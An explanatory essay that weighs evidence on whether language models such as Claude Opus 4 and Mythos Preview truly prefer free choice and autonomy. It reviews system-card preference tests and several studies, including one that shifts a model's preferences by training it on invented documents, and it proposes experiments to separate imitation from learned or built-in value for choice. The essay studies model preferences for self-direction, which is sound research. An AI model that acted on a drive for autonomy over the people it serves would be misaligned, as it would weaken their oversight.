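Anthropic's 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, includes a test of task preferences. The model saw two tasks at a time and had to complete whichever it preferred. Some tasks were specific requests, some were "free choice" prompts such as "Respond however you wish", and some let the model do nothing. Over 75 rounds, each task gained rating points when the model picked it and lost points when the model picked the other task. Free-choice tasks earned higher ratings than specific requests, which Anthropic says "may indicate valuing autonomy and self-direction".

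The free-choice prompts had other advantages, though. Claude Opus 4 also tended to prefer easier tasks, and a prompt that accepts any answer is among the easiest. Such a prompt also has option value, because the model can write whatever comes most readily. Anthropic doesn't describe matching the two kinds of task for difficulty or content.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that content matters. The researchers let language models write about anything they liked, then derived questions that would prompt similar writing. Twenty models from ten providers then chose between these "leisure" questions and real questions from Quora, and answered the one they chose. The models almost always preferred the leisure questions. Those questions told the models what to write about, so the freedom to decide could not explain the preference. Claude Opus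 4 could also have preferred free-choice tasks for their content rather than for the freedom they gave.

That explanation is uncertain too, because the leisure questions were synthetic and people wrote the others. The models preferred well-written questions, which may have given the synthetic ones an advantage. A better comparison, which Wang and colleagues didn't include, would follow the yoked monkey experiment. It would offer a model a choice between a free prompt and a specific request for what it wrote the last time it got a free prompt.

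Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger test with 3,600 tasks. Another model scored each task on seven dimensions, including agency. Mythos Preview was the only model tested whose preferences had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency. But helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted its preferences best. Tasks that leave a model more room to act may also be harder or more complex, so the correlation can't show that agency itself attracted the model.

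In another comparison from the same card, five models chose between changes to their own situation and being slightly helpful to a user. On average, they chose the ability to end interactions 23% of the time, compared with 88% for forming lasting relationships. If the models valued every extra option for its own sake, they should have chosen the ability to end interactions more often, even if they never expected to use it.

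It is also difficult to measure how much reward a language model would give up for something it prefers. In the reward condition of one test in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could read letters on four themes, one of which carried a reward ten times larger. The model still read slightly more letters on its usual favourite, an average of 3.6 per run compared with 3.3. In one run, it also became fixated on coins. Researchers can't use forgone rewards to measure the strength of a preference unless they know how much the model values the reward, and it may place very little value on a coin in a simulated world.

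Even a properly matched two-stage test could mislead. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 models repeated choices between two options, X and Y, that were rewarded equally often. The models almost always started with X, and early wins kept them choosing it. People split their choices evenly on average. If X had been the free square, the result would have looked like a strong preference for choice. To rule this out, experimenters would need to swap the labels and positions across many separate runs.

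### Imitating people who like freedom

Language models learn from human writing, much of which praises freedom and independence. A model's stated wish for more choice may be a continuation of this kind of text. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Mythos Preview for Anthropic's system card, found that the model's reported beliefs about itself closely matched a section of the document Anthropic uses to describe Claude's character. The model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose.

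*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) criticizes system-card assessments for inferring a model's self-image after the fact, and instead asks models to compare attributes and choose which they would rather have. This measures models' stated preferences more systematically, but a model could still have learned its answers from human text.

Making a model carry out the task it picks doesn't solve the problem either, because training text can change what a model does as well as what it says. *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI, including one set that described users as mostly exploitative. The copies were trained to predict text and were not rewarded for any choice of task. The study then used Wang and colleagues' method, in which the model has to complete the task it picks. The preference for helping the user over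 a third party was 1.57 in the original model and 0.15 after training on the documents about exploitative users. The pattern was less clear in a second model. Documents about the joy of choosing might shift a preference for free choice in the same way.

Imitation could also reproduce subtler effects of choice. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. The model was either told it could choose freely, with a hint that one essay would be more useful, or ordered to write a particular one. The researchers expected this wording to make no difference, but it affected how consistent the model's later statements were with its essay. People show a similar effect in cognitive dissonance experiments, and GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of many of these. The result shows that a model's later statements can depend on whether it was told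 it had a choice, but not that it would seek out a choice.

### Separating the three sources

An experiment could distinguish imitation, cached value and a built-in reward by varying each one separately. It would start with small networks that have never seen text. Half would train on tasks where the free state contains a better button, and half on tasks where all buttons give the same reward. Both groups would make the same number of choices and collect the same total reward. Within each group, half the networks would also receive a bonus of 0.13 for every free choice.

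The experimenters would then freeze the weights and test every agent on new tasks with equal payoffs, new symbols and random positions. Agents trained with neither useful choices nor a bonus would show how much apparent preference comes from noise and the learning rule. If agents trained with useful choices but no bonus preferred the free state more than these baseline agents did, they would have a cached value for choice.

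Next, the experimenters would resume training with the forced button giving 0.05 more reward than the free ones. This difference is needed because a policy-gradient agent might keep a learned preference if the rewards were equal. An agent with only a learned preference should eventually switch to forced choice, while an agent with the bonus should keep choosing freely, since free choice is still worth 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08 more to it.

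A second part would test imitation by training copies of one language model on different sets of documents, one in praise of making one's own choices, one in praise of following good advice, and one on an unrelated subject. Each copy would then take the two-stage test twice, once with words such as "choose" and once with meaningless symbols whose consequences it had to discover. On forced trials, it would have to repeat its choice from an earlier free trial.

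| Source of the preference | Who should show it | With meaningless symbols | After forced choice pays 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Language models, especially after text that praises choice | Probably weaker | Fades |
| Cached value | Agents that have made useful choices, with or without text | Carries over if the agent detects that it has a choice | Fades |
| Built-in bonus of 0.13 | Any agent with the bonus in its reward | Appears once the agent learns what the symbols lead to | Lasts |

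The comparison between documents is the strongest test of imitation. A test with symbols is less decisive, because a model could learn from text to value choice in general and then apply that preference in a situation with no familiar words.

Large language models would remain harder to interpret than the small networks, because the three sources can overlap. Developers often train these models further on ratings from people or other AI systems. If the raters liked answers that expressed a love of freedom, this training would reinforce a preference the model had first imitated, which would then come partly from human text and partly from the reward.
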